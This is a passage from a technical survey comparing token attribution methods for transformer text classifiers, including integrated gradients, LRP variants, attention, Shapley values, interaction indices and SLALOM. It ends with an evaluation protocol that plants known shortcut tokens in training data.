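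Choosing a baseline for text is difficult because any ordinary text carries some information. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero-length vector represents the extreme of unimportance. They concede that all-zero embeddings do not correspond to a valid text, and they advise checking that the model's score for the baseline is near zero.

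*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for the mask token instead, the placeholder that stands for a hidden word in fill-in-the-blank training. This training teaches a model to treat the mask as a missing word. Models like GPT-2, which read left to right and predict the next token, have no mask token. The paper argues that zero embeddings and padding tokens (used to fill out short texts) are unfamiliar inputs to these models, which never learned to treat them as missing information.

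The argument is sensible, but the one direct comparison here goes against it. Aghababaei and colleagues tried zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines on their RoBERTa model, which was trained with masked words. They left the special tokens at the start and end of the text unchanged. They then measured how much the output changed when they removed the highest-scoring words, or kept only those. The four baselines performed similarly, but the mask baseline was consistently the worst, possibly because pre-training hides only a fraction of the words at a time, so a text made entirely of masks is also unfamiliar. The researchers chose the zero baseline, partly because the model's output for it was closest to zero. Like all deletion tests, these have the weakness that words can interact.

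Whatever the baseline, the points between it and the input do not correspond to real text. The vector halfway from zero to "sorry", for example, is not the embedding of any word, and training puts few constraints on what the model does there. Aghababaei and colleagues mention a variant whose route stays closer to the embeddings of real words, but they left it out of their comparison because it requires a lot of computation and had not consistently improved results on RoBERTa in earlier tests.

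### Layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also gets around saturation. It compares each unit's value with its value on a reference input and passes these differences, rather than slopes, back from the logit through the network. In g, with an all-zero reference, p + q and the output both change by 2. The ratio of the changes is 1, so each phrase gets a score of 1, although the gradient is 0. In tests by Aghababaei and colleagues, DeepLIFT took a tenth of the time of integrated gradients but did clearly worse on their deletion measures.

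Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no reference input. It starts with the logit as the relevance of the output and hands it down layer by layer. As Arras and colleagues describe it, if a unit j computes z_j = Σ_i z_i·w_ij + b_j, then each input i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j

If a unit's value of 3 is the sum of 2 from one input and 1 from another, the unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the first input and one third to the second. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Nonlinear functions that act on one number at a time pass relevance through unchanged. The relevances in every layer add up to the logit, except for whatever the constants b_j absorb.

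A transformer also multiplies computed numbers together, which this rule does not cover. An attention step outputs a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight, and both the weights and the vectors depend on the text. There are two main solutions.

CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then goes to the value vectors, and none to the queries and keys that determined the weights. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives half to each factor. The half that goes to the weights continues back through the softmax, the formula that turns query-key matches into weights, and from there to the queries and keys. For a match score s_i with weight w_i, the softmax rule is

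R(s_i) = s_i · (R(w_i) − w_i · Σ_k R(w_k))

which is gradient times input applied to that one step.

In the toy f, 1 point of the logit of 3 comes from the clause and 2 come from the product of a and b. Equal splitting gives "sorry" and "hear" 1 point each, the same as integrated gradients. If a acts as the attention weight and b as the value, the constant-weight rule gives "sorry" 0 and "hear" 2. Likewise, in a real transformer, CP-LRP gives no credit to a word that only directs attention to another word.

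LRP's scores can also depend on how a function is programmed, not only on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance, which gradients and integrated gradients have. In the toy g, if min(1, p + q) is a single unit, LRP passes the relevance of 2 through it and gives each phrase 1. But min(1, p + q) can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q), where a ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with 0. With both phrases present, the ReLU outputs 0, the constant absorbs all the relevance, and both phrases get 0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already pointed out that LRP reduces to gradient times input in networks whose units are all piecewise linear, such as ReLUs, so the saturation problem returns there.

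*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that AttnLRP's equal split has this problem too. For example, if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 3 and 4, their product is 24. A program that computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃ gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the bracket, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the program computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), they are 12, 6 and 6. In a small image classifier with attention but no softmax, where the order of multiplication doesn't change the output, the AttnLRP scores from the two orders correlated at only 0.79. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering, so the finding is a reason for caution about ordinary transformers but doesn't demonstrate an error in them.

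Their second experiment used ordinary BERT classifiers on two film-review datasets, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). They compared each method with leave-one-out, which masks one token at a time and records the change in the logit. They also removed tokens in order of score, once starting with the lowest and once with the highest. With a good method, the model's output should stay much higher when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first. The last two columns below give the difference between the two orders. Attention Rollout, included for comparison, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

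| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Same, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

You et al. conclude that propagating relevance through the softmax is a major source of error, because skipping this step raised the correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.52. Skipping it helped most in the middle and later layers. They suggest two reasons. First, when all match scores are equal, the attention weights are still positive, so LRP assigns relevance that reflects a default rather than the text. Second, the softmax rule is a linear approximation, which can completely miss the effect of removing a token.

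The case against AttnLRP is weaker than it looks from the first column. The two LRP variants are practically tied on IMDB, and AttnLRP has a slightly larger removal gap on SST. Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard. It gives 2, 2 and 1 for the toy f, double counting as gradient times input does, and 0 and 0 for g, so a method that agreed with it perfectly would miss both stock phrases in g. On IMDB, leave-one-out has less than half the removal gap of either LRP variant, probably because the verdict is repeated in long reviews and no single word is essential. Integrated gradients did badly on both measures, so its low figures are harder to explain away.

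### Attention weights

Attention weights look like ready-made attribution scores because they are positive, they add up to 1 for each token, and the model already computes them. Many researchers have displayed the weights that the classification token gives to the other tokens, taking either the average or the maximum over heads.

The trouble is that a weight says how much of a token's value vector the model takes, but not what the vector contains. Lopardo and colleagues analyse a classifier with one attention layer. With a single head its logit is

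f = Σ_t α_t · (u · v_t)

where α_t is the attention weight of token t, v_t its value vector and u the output weights. Suppose "sorry" has a weight of 0.7 and u·v = 0, while "frightening" has a weight of 0.3 and u·v = 5. The logit is 1.5, and all of it comes from "frightening", although "sorry" has the brighter highlight. If u·v were −5, the highlight would look exactly the same. In the example sentence from their paper, both attention-based scores ranked "popular" first, and the other five methods did not.

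Depth makes this worse, because after the first layer every position mixes information from the whole text. Attention Rollout tracks some of this mixing but leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

Researchers argued for years about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Lopardo and colleagues trace the debate to Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should correlate with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither held in their experiments. In the same year, Serrano and Smith changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy and unreliable indicator of a token's importance.

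Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, also in 2019, mainly to the second test. Jain and Wallace had swapped in new attention weights but left the rest of the model unchanged, producing a combination that training would never have reached. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. They argued that the earlier results did not rule out attention as one explanation, even if it is not the only one. They largely agreed with Jain and Wallace about the low correlations in the first test. Later studies found that such alternative attention patterns perform poorly, which suggests that models learn something useful in their attention. A 2022 review by Bibal and colleagues concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the task, and attention does seem to reflect grammar fairly well.

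For stock phrases, the value-vector objection is decisive against raw attention weights, whichever side won that argument. Even recent defenders of attention no longer use raw weights alone. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) concede that the weights do not directly determine outputs. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the logit with respect to it, so a weight counts only if it affects the label. They also discard negative gradients, which removes evidence against the label.

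### Head-based Token Attribution

Using ActorCorr, the film reviews with planted actor names, Eshuijs and colleagues showed that a few late attention heads in GPT-2 carry the effect of a name to the label. They then built Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) to measure what each token contributes to such heads, which raw attention does not show.

The method first defines a logit difference for any vector z inside the network, LD(z) = z·(u_A − u_B), where u_A and u_B are the output weights of the two labels. A large positive or negative value means that z favours one label over the other. HTA then looks at the last position, where GPT-2 produces its answer, and keeps only the heads whose output there has a logit difference above a threshold. The score of token i is

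HTA_i = Σ_h A_h(T, i) · LD(x_i · W_h)

The sum runs over the selected heads. A_h(T, i) is the attention weight from the last position T to token i, x_i is the vector at token i's position as it enters the head's layer, and W_h combines the head's value and output matrices. The first factor is the raw attention weight, and the second is the label information the head would take from that position, so a token with a weight of 0.7 but no label information gets 0.

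To test HTA, Eshuijs and colleagues scored the name in each of 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the planted Bad actor and once with a random name. They did the same with integrated gradients and with LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. They ignored the sign of the scores and, for names of several tokens, used either the sum of the token scores or the largest one.

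They used two measures of how well the scores separate planted names from random ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted name scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Cohen's d is the distance between the two average scores in units of their spread:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

AUROC reaches its maximum once the two groups no longer overlap, but d keeps growing as the gap widens. A wide gap matters because a user has to pick a cut-off from a few examples.

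HTA and LIME both had a higher AUROC than integrated gradients across the range of name frequencies. Their AUROCs were similar, but HTA did better than LIME on Cohen's d. The paper shows these results only as plots. HTA also takes much less compute, since it needs only one forward pass and no gradients. LIME needed thousands of passes according to the paper's main text, but one thousand according to its appendix.

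The comparison favours HTA in some ways, partly because HTA's design came from studying planted names in the same kind of model. The paper also reports LIME's settings but not the baseline or number of steps for integrated gradients, and GPT-2 has no obvious baseline. The test measures only whether a name scores higher when it is planted than when it is random. Someone looking for an unknown cue needs to know whether the planted name stands out from the other words in its review, which the test does not measure.

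On ordinary reviews without planted names, the top five words per text included 29 known sentiment words each for HTA and LIME, and 16 for integrated gradients. One review ended with "Rating: 4/10". HTA gave its highest score to "10", LIME to "vampire" and integrated gradients to "annoy". Eshuijs and colleagues count this as a success for HTA because ratings are a well-known shortcut. It seems likely that this model used the rating, but they did not test this by deleting it.

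The researchers got better evidence by switching these heads off, which cut the accuracy loss from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on positive reviews with the Bad actor's name recovered to 81.4%, less than a point below reviews with the original actor. On negative reviews with the Good actor's name, it rose from about 32% to 61.8%, still 11 points below reviews with the original actor. This confirms that the heads carry most of the effect of the names, although it does not test the scores of individual tokens. Eshuijs and colleagues add that later heads can sometimes take over from disabled ones, so the same repair may not work elsewhere.

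HTA may be less suited to stock phrases than to names, because it credits the position where the model stores the label information, which may not be the word the information came from. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that if a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its final full stop, HTA will highlight the full stop. Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, no position before the last word of "I'm sorry to hear that" can represent the whole phrase, so the highlight could fall on "that" or on the punctuation after it. In BERT, where information moves in both directions, the highlight could fall anywhere in the text.

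## Scores from removing words, and credit for whole phrases

Gradients and relevance scores require access to a network's internals. A simpler approach, which needs only the classifier's output, is to remove some of the words, run the classifier again and measure how much the logit changes. This resembles the definition of reliance, which also compares a text with and without a cue. The results depend on which words are removed together and what replaces them, and a phrase is hard to score if its words have no effect when removed separately.

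### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one token at a time. Let N be the set of all d tokens in a text, and v(S) the logit when only the tokens in the set S remain. The score of token i is

LOO_i = v(N) − v(N without i)

which takes d + 1 runs of the classifier. For the toy f = 2ab + c, the scores of 2, 2 and 1 count the phrase twice. For someone who only wants to notice the phrase, this is not a bad result, since its two words stand out.

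For g = 2·min(1, p + q), both scores are 0, so leave-one-out highlights neither stock phrase. Sarpong and Commey explain that leave-one-out measures what a feature adds when all the others are present and ignores every other combination.

### LIME

LIME removes many tokens at once, at random, and summarises the results with a linear formula. The software generates a large number of masks, often a few thousand. A mask z has a 1 for each token it keeps and a 0 for each token it removes. After running the classifier on every masked text, the software finds the intercept φ_0 and the token scores φ_i that minimise

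Σ_z π(z) · (v(z) − φ_0 − Σ_i φ_i·z_i)²

The kernel π(z) gives more weight to masked texts that are similar to the original. A complexity penalty usually pushes small scores to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

When LIME uses all eight masks of f with equal weights, its best fit is −0.5 + a + b + c. Each word and the clause get a score of 1, and the formula predicts 2.5 for the full reply instead of 3. For g the best fit is 0.5 + p + q, so LIME detects both stock phrases. It can do this because some masks remove both at once.

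The kernel can undo this. If it puts nearly all the weight on the full text and the texts with one token missing, the fit reproduces leave-one-out, and both scores for g fall to 0. If it instead halves the weight for each missing phrase, both scores are 0.67. So whether LIME can reveal redundant cues depends on a setting that many users never look at.

Random masks also rarely keep a long phrase whole. If each word has a 50% chance of being kept, then on average one mask in 32 keeps all five words of "I'm sorry to hear that", or about 156 out of 5,000.

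### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a text, imagine adding the tokens one at a time in random order and crediting each with the change in the logit when it arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by the set S of tokens that arrive before token i gives

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

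where S runs over all sets of tokens without i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the tokens in S arrive before i.

In f, "sorry" gets 2 points if "hear" is already there and 0 otherwise. Each case covers three of the six orders, so "sorry" scores 1, and so does "hear". The clause always adds 1, so all three scores are 1, the same as with integrated gradients, and they add up to the logit. But the phrase supplies two thirds of the logit, and these scores make it look like two separate words, each no more important than the clause. In g, whichever phrase is added first gets 2 and the other gets 0, so both average 1, and neither is hidden.

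*TracLLM* (2025), which traces a language model's answer to passages in a long input, includes a proof that a passage's Shapley value is above zero both when any one of several passages is enough to produce the answer and when the model needs all of them. The passage gets credit in the first case from orders that add it first, and in the second from orders that add it last.

Each word's share of the credit shrinks as the phrase gets longer. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points only if all five words of "I'm sorry to hear that" are present, and adds 1 point for a specific clause.

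| Method | Score of each word | Sum over the phrase | Score of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| LIME with equal weights | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |

A reader who looks for the highest-scoring word would find the phrase with leave-one-out but miss it with the other two methods, even though the phrase counts twice as much as the clause. A real classifier may need only two or three of the phrase's five words, which would dilute its credit less.

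The argument for Shapley values is that no other rule has all four of the following properties. The scores add up to v(N) minus the value of the empty text, interchangeable tokens get equal scores (symmetry), a token that never changes the output gets 0, and if two functions are added together, their scores add up too. These requirements are reasonable, but as with integrated gradients, the even split comes from the symmetry requirement, not from the classifier.

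Exact Shapley values require the logits of all 2^d subsets of the text. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, and a 50-token reply has about 10^15 subsets. Software therefore estimates the values by sampling, for example from random orders of the tokens. The error then shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In f, where "sorry" gets either 0 or 2, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.1. For a 50-token reply, 100 orders take about 5,000 runs of the classifier.

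KernelSHAP, another common option, uses the same regression as LIME with a particular kernel. A mask that keeps k of d tokens gets the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of such masks. Lundberg and Lee proved that with all masks included, and with the fit forced to be exact for the full and the empty text, the regression returns the Shapley values. For a text of 20 tokens, the masks that keep 19 have about five times the total weight of the masks that keep 10. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, cite the SHAP library's default of 2,048 masks plus an allowance for the length of the text.

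### What removing a word leaves behind

All these formulas assume that v(S) is meaningful, but removing words creates a new text. "I'm to hear that" is ungrammatical, and a classifier trained on real replies was not trained on anything like it, so its output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Replacing the word with a special token avoids joining its neighbours together, but the measured change then combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of adding the token. If every [MASK] token lowered the "empathic" logit by 0.3 whatever it replaced, leave-one-out would add 0.3 to the score of every word, including "to" and "that". Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022) found a similar artefact in *GrammarSHAP*. When their replacement material included the separator token that BERT-type models use to mark the end of a text, the separator received a high score. They switched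 to [MASK], which also made their method about 60 times faster because it no longer had to run through a set of replacement texts. Zafar and colleagues instead used the token for unknown words, so studies that report "SHAP scores" may have tested texts altered in different ways.

A mask may also fail to remove the word. BERT learned to guess hidden words in its earlier training, and in "I'm [MASK] to hear that" there are few good guesses besides "sorry" and "glad". If the network fills the gap internally, the logit may hardly move, and the score for "sorry" will be too low.

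Sometimes the shortened text is grammatical but means something else. Deleting "don't" from "Sorry, I don't want to hear about it" turns a refusal into an offer to listen. A jump in the logit would then be correct behaviour, not evidence of a shortcut, because deleting the word also changed the concept.

Methods differ in how much of the text they remove. Leave-one-out removes one token, so most of the text remains intact. A Shapley value averages over texts of every length, and half of the comparisons involve texts missing more than about half of their words. These texts are the least natural inputs, but they are also the ones that reveal redundancy, because when either of two cues is enough for the prediction, removing one has no visible effect until the other is also gone. No choice of masks avoids both unnatural inputs and missed redundancy.

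Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative that defines v(S) as the model's average output over realistic texts containing the words in S, instead of its output when a fixed token replaces the other words. This conditional version stays close to real data, but it can credit a word that the model does not use. Suppose the word "your" and a specific clause always occur together, in half of all replies, and the logit is c, which is 1 when the clause is present and 0 otherwise. With nothing known, the expected logit is 0.5. Knowing that "your" is present raises it to 1, because the clause must then be present too. The Shapley values are therefore 0.25 each for "your" and the clause, although the model has no term for "your". With a fixed replacement, "your" gets 0 and the clause gets 1.

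Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the other version tests the model on inputs it will never receive. For detecting reliance on a stock phrase, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because a score that reflects correlations in the data cannot separate correlation from reliance. But the objection from Aas and colleagues still applies, and is the main reason to confirm any score with edits that keep the text natural.

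### Scoring a phrase as one unit

If a researcher has a phrase in mind, the simplest remedy for divided credit is to combine the scores of its tokens. The table for "I'm sorry to hear that" shows that the right way to combine them depends on the method. The Shapley values add up to the correct 2 points, but the largest is only 0.4. The leave-one-out scores add up to 10, but the largest is the correct 2. Researchers who compare methods on phrases need to report how they combined the token scores, because this choice alone can reverse a ranking.

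Even adding up Shapley values can give a misleading score for a phrase when another cue has the same effect. In a variant of g, a reply gets 2 points if it contains "condolences", or both "sorry" and "hear", or all three. The Shapley value of "condolences" is 1.33, and "sorry" and "hear" get 0.33 each. The phrase's total is therefore 0.67, half the score of "condolences", although either cue is sufficient alone. The phrase scores lower because it takes effect only once both of its words have been added, and "condolences" has often been added before then and been credited with the 2 points.

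Masking the phrase as one unit corrects this. If "sorry" and "hear" are always kept or masked together, the phrase and "condolences" each score 1. Zafar and colleagues call this the direct method, and they call adding up token scores the indirect method. The direct method also requires less computation, because a text split into 10 units has 1,024 subsets however many tokens it contains. In their experiments, the units were whole sentences, and SHAP rankings of sentences varied less between repeated runs than rankings of tokens did.

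People also labelled texts more accurately with whole sentences highlighted than with single tokens. This supports highlighting sentences to help readers, but sentences are too long to isolate many stock phrases. For example, "I'm so sorry to hear that you lost your job a week after moving" contains both the condolence and the engagement with the person's situation, and one score for the sentence can't separate them.

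Hierarchical explanations score words, then short phrases, then clauses, up to the whole text, to avoid choosing a single size of unit. Mosca and colleagues' method, GrammarSHAP, gets its groups of words from a grammatical parser and runs KernelSHAP at each level, masking complete groups. They compared it with PartitionSHAP, which repeatedly splits the text in two, and with ordinary KernelSHAP scores added up over the same grammatical groups. On a laptop, the average time per text was 2 seconds for PartitionSHAP, 183 seconds for GrammarSHAP and 3,554 seconds for the added-up scores.

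Part of GrammarSHAP's advantage comes from the switch to [MASK], not from masking whole groups. The evidence about explanation quality is also limited, because Mosca and colleagues judged the explanations by eye on a handful of reviews. In those examples, the added-up scores showed only evidence for the predicted label, while GrammarSHAP also showed evidence against it. Evidence against the predicted label matters for an audit because a stock phrase may push the classifier towards "empathic" even in a reply that it labels as not empathic.

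A parser would probably keep "sorry to hear that" together, but a cue such as "redirect talk:", the opening that pushed Wikipedia comments towards the non-toxic label, may not match any grammatical unit. Other hierarchical methods use the classifier instead of a parser to determine the groups. Mosca and colleagues mention one by Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), which starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the interaction between the parts is weakest.

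One can also mask each run of consecutive words in turn. A 50-word reply has 285 runs of one to six words, so this takes less than a seventh of the model evaluations that SHAP uses by default. The longest runs will tend to have the highest scores, though, because they remove the most text. A run can be identified as a phrase if its score differs from the sum of its parts' scores.

### Interaction indices

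An interaction index measures this difference directly. For two tokens i and j and a set T of other tokens, the basic quantity is

Δ_ij(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

For "sorry" and "hear" in f, this is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 when the clause is absent, and 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 when it is present. For the two stock phrases in g, it is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. A positive value indicates synergy, a negative value indicates redundancy, and zero means that the two effects add up (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024, *shapiq*). The sign therefore distinguishes the two situations that make single-token scores misleading. Checking one suspected pair in one text takes only four runs of the classifier.

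In real classifiers, Δ_ij(T) varies with T, and the Shapley interaction index averages it over all T, much as a Shapley value averages a token's effect. Other indices adjust these averages so that the scores for tokens and pairs together add up to the logit. One of them, k-SII, gives the toy f scores of 0 for "sorry", 0 for "hear", 1 for the clause and 2 for the pair, which match the formula. It gives the toy g scores of 2 for each phrase and −2 for the pair.

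Pairwise scores can't show that a longer phrase works as a unit. Suppose the classifier adds 2 points only when all five words of "I'm sorry to hear that" are present. Pairwise k-SII gives each of the ten pairs 0.5 and each word −0.6. The total is still 2, but a user might conclude that "sorry" counts against empathy. The Shapley–Taylor index, which puts more emphasis on the largest groups it covers, gives each word 0 and each pair 0.2. Neither result shows one phrase worth 2 points. That requires computing interactions among groups of five tokens, and a 50-token text has more than two million such groups.

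Interactions also depend on the scale. In f, the phrase and the clause do not interact, because their points add up. But the probabilities are 0.95 with both, 0.88 with the phrase alone, 0.73 with the clause alone and 0.50 with neither, which gives an interaction of about −0.16. Anyone who computes interactions from probabilities will find redundancy between cues that the classifier treats separately, only because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

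Attention weights cannot replace this calculation, even though they also link pairs of tokens. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, Eggen and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent correlations between attention weights and Shapley interaction values.

### What current tools compute, and what it costs

The main open-source tool for these indices is shapiq, the package that Muschalik and colleagues introduced. Its October 2026 version, 1.8.0, computes Shapley values and interactions among any number of features, although it can't reduce the number of subsets. Its worked example for text, *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, treats each word of "I really loved this amazing film" as a player and replaces absent words with [MASK]. Six words have 64 subsets, so exact scores are easy to compute. For their benchmarks, Muschalik and colleagues evaluated all subsets only for problems with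 up to 16 players, which already takes up to 65,536 runs per problem.

For longer inputs, the package estimates interactions from a fixed number of classifier runs. Its example for large numbers of features uses 2,000 runs and the ProxySPEX estimator. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer estimator, ProxySHAP. ProxySHAP runs the classifier on a sample of masked texts and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the outputs from the masks. It then calculates the trees' interactions exactly, which is fast because words can interact in a tree only if they occur on the same path from root to leaf.

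The trees only approximate the classifier, so the interactions computed from them can be wrong. Thies and colleagues add an optional correction, estimated from the differences between the trees' predictions and the classifier's real outputs. For interactions among up to k features, the correction's variance grows roughly in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs, where n is the number of features. In a review of 200 tokens, n^(k−1) is 200 for pairs and 40,000 for triples, and the number of runs should be much larger than that. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, and shapiq leaves it off by default.

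On 54 datasets, including some with text, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, previously the best method for small budgets, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best for large ones. It also worked with thousands of features. This is clear progress on the computation, but error is measured against the exact interaction index of the same masked inputs, so an estimate with zero error would still include every distortion that the masks introduce.

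When a researcher already suspects certain stock phrases, reducing the number of players is usually better than doing more runs. Splitting a reply into the phrase, any other suspected cues and a few remaining clauses might give eight players and 256 subsets, few enough to compute interactions of every size exactly. A search for unsuspected phrases can't use this method, because the researcher doesn't know where to draw the boundaries.

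### SLALOM: two scores per token

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, question whether one score per token can describe a transformer at all. An additive function has the form

F = b + w(t_1) + w(t_2) + ... + w(t_n)

where each token t_i contributes a fixed weight. LIME fits such a function, and people often read Shapley values and relevance scores in the same way, expecting the logit to fall by 1 if they delete a token with a score of 1.

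Their proof uses a text that repeats a single word, such as "perfect". In an additive function, every extra "perfect" adds the same amount. In a transformer, the attention weights add up to 1, so attention averages the value vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. The feed-forward network and every later layer therefore receive the same input whether the text contains one "perfect" or ten, and the logit is the same. So a transformer can't represent any additive function except constants and functions that depend only on the first token.

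The proof omits position information and treats BERT's classification token as an ordinary token. In a real BERT classifier, a special token precedes the repeated words, so the inputs are not all identical and the output could in principle depend on the number of repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size could not learn to undo the averaging for all possible texts. To test this, they generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", and drew each text's label from the logit given by adding its words' weights. Simple networks without attention learned this additive rule fairly well, but unmodified transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared.

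One four-layer BERT model gave a logit of 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", and −2.5 for "worst worst". It gave "worst perfect" a logit of 0.0, but an additive function that fits the other four results must give −2.6, even if it can use different weights for the first and second position.

This shows that Shapley values are a poor guide to the effect of removing several words together. The values aren't wrong, since they divide up a logit according to a stated rule, whatever the function, and neither f nor g is additive either. Another reason a repeated cue can look unimportant is that its copies share the credit. If ten copies of a word produce the same logit as one, each copy gets about a tenth of the credit.

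Their alternative is SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token a value v and an importance s, and models the logit as a weighted average:

F = Σ_i α_i · v(t_i), where α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j))

The value is the logit the token would produce alone. The importance is how much weight the token gets relative to the others. For example, suppose "perfect" has a value of 2.5, "worst" has a value of −2.6, and the two are equally important. The model then predicts −0.05 for the two together, close to the real output. In a film review, the word "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

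Leemann and colleagues fit these scores in two ways. The fast version uses random pairs of tokens from the text, and the more precise one uses copies of the text with up to five random tokens deleted. When they removed up to ten tokens and predicted the change in output, the precise version had 70% less squared error than the next-best method, LRP. But in tests that depend only on the ranking of tokens, SLALOM on average did about as well as SHAP or worse. With 5,000 samples per text, the fast version took 2.0 seconds, the precise one 3.8, LIME 3.9 and SHAP 11.6.

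The fast version's inputs are pairs of random words, which are unlike real reviews. A worse problem for stock phrases is that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases, as Leemann and colleagues acknowledge. In the toy f, "sorry" and "hear" each have a logit of 0 alone, and an average of zeros is 0, so no choice of importances can produce the 2 points that the words have together. SLALOM can represent g, where either phrase gives 2 and both together also give 2, so it is better suited to redundant cues than to phrases whose words have an effect only together.

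Its most relevant result concerns single words. Leemann and colleagues computed SLALOM scores for about 1,200 tokens from 15 IMDB film reviews, using a BERT sentiment classifier, and kept the tokens with an importance above 2. Several of these had strongly negative values but express no clear criticism, including "somehow", "anyway", "maybe", "however" and "surprised". When the researchers made four small changes to a positive review, such as adding some of these words, the classifier's label switched to negative, although the review's content was essentially the same.

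This goes further than the "charles" example from the paper on integrated gradients, because Leemann and colleagues changed the text and observed the effect. But they edited a single review by hand to produce an error, and they describe no comparison with four equally small changes using words with neutral scores. Some of the words may also be weak evidence of a bad review, since "somehow" and "anyway" often accompany grudging praise. The example shows that the classifier can give such words too much weight, but not how often they change its label on unedited reviews.

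## Do the methods find a phrase the model is known to use?

The SLALOM experiment showed that a classifier reacted to words like "somehow". But nobody knew beforehand which words the classifier relied on, so the experiment could not show how many of them the method had missed. Counting misses requires a model with a known shortcut, which Bastings and colleagues created by planting one themselves. Their protocol is still the most direct test of whether attribution methods find a cue that a classifier uses.

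### Planting the shortcut

The protocol starts with a guess about the kind of shortcut a model might learn. Bastings and colleagues tried three kinds, all made of artificial tokens that never occur in the original data:

- Single token: #0 anywhere in a text means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

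The two-token shortcuts loosely resemble stock phrases. In the toy f, "sorry" raises the logit only if "hear" is present, which is a token-in-context rule. Order matters in real phrases too, since "I'm sorry to hear that" is a condolence and "I hear you're not even sorry" is an accusation. Bastings and colleagues had ratings like "3 out of 10" in mind, where "3" alone does not indicate a bad review. But each shortcut has only two planted tokens, which can be up to 50 tokens apart.

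The researchers made each synthetic example by taking a random text from a real dataset, inserting the tokens at random positions, and setting the label according to the rule, regardless of the text's content. They added enough of these to make each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels. This teaches the model that one token alone doesn't indicate the label, and that a text containing a strange token is not necessarily synthetic.

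They then trained one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data only, and tested both on texts that all contained the shortcut. They used three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2, about 20 tokens each), whole film reviews (IMDB, about ten times longer), and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. On all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the BERT model trained on mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the test texts correctly, while the one trained on the original data got 50% right. Training on the mixed data lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

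The 50% matters as much as the 99.7%, because it shows that nothing else in the synthetic texts predicts the label. But in many of these texts, the planted label happens to agree with what the text says, so ordinary words could also contribute to the prediction. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with texts in which the planted label always contradicted the original one, and got very similar results.

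### Precision and rank

The next step is to check whether each method puts the planted tokens at the top of its ranking. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that are planted, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

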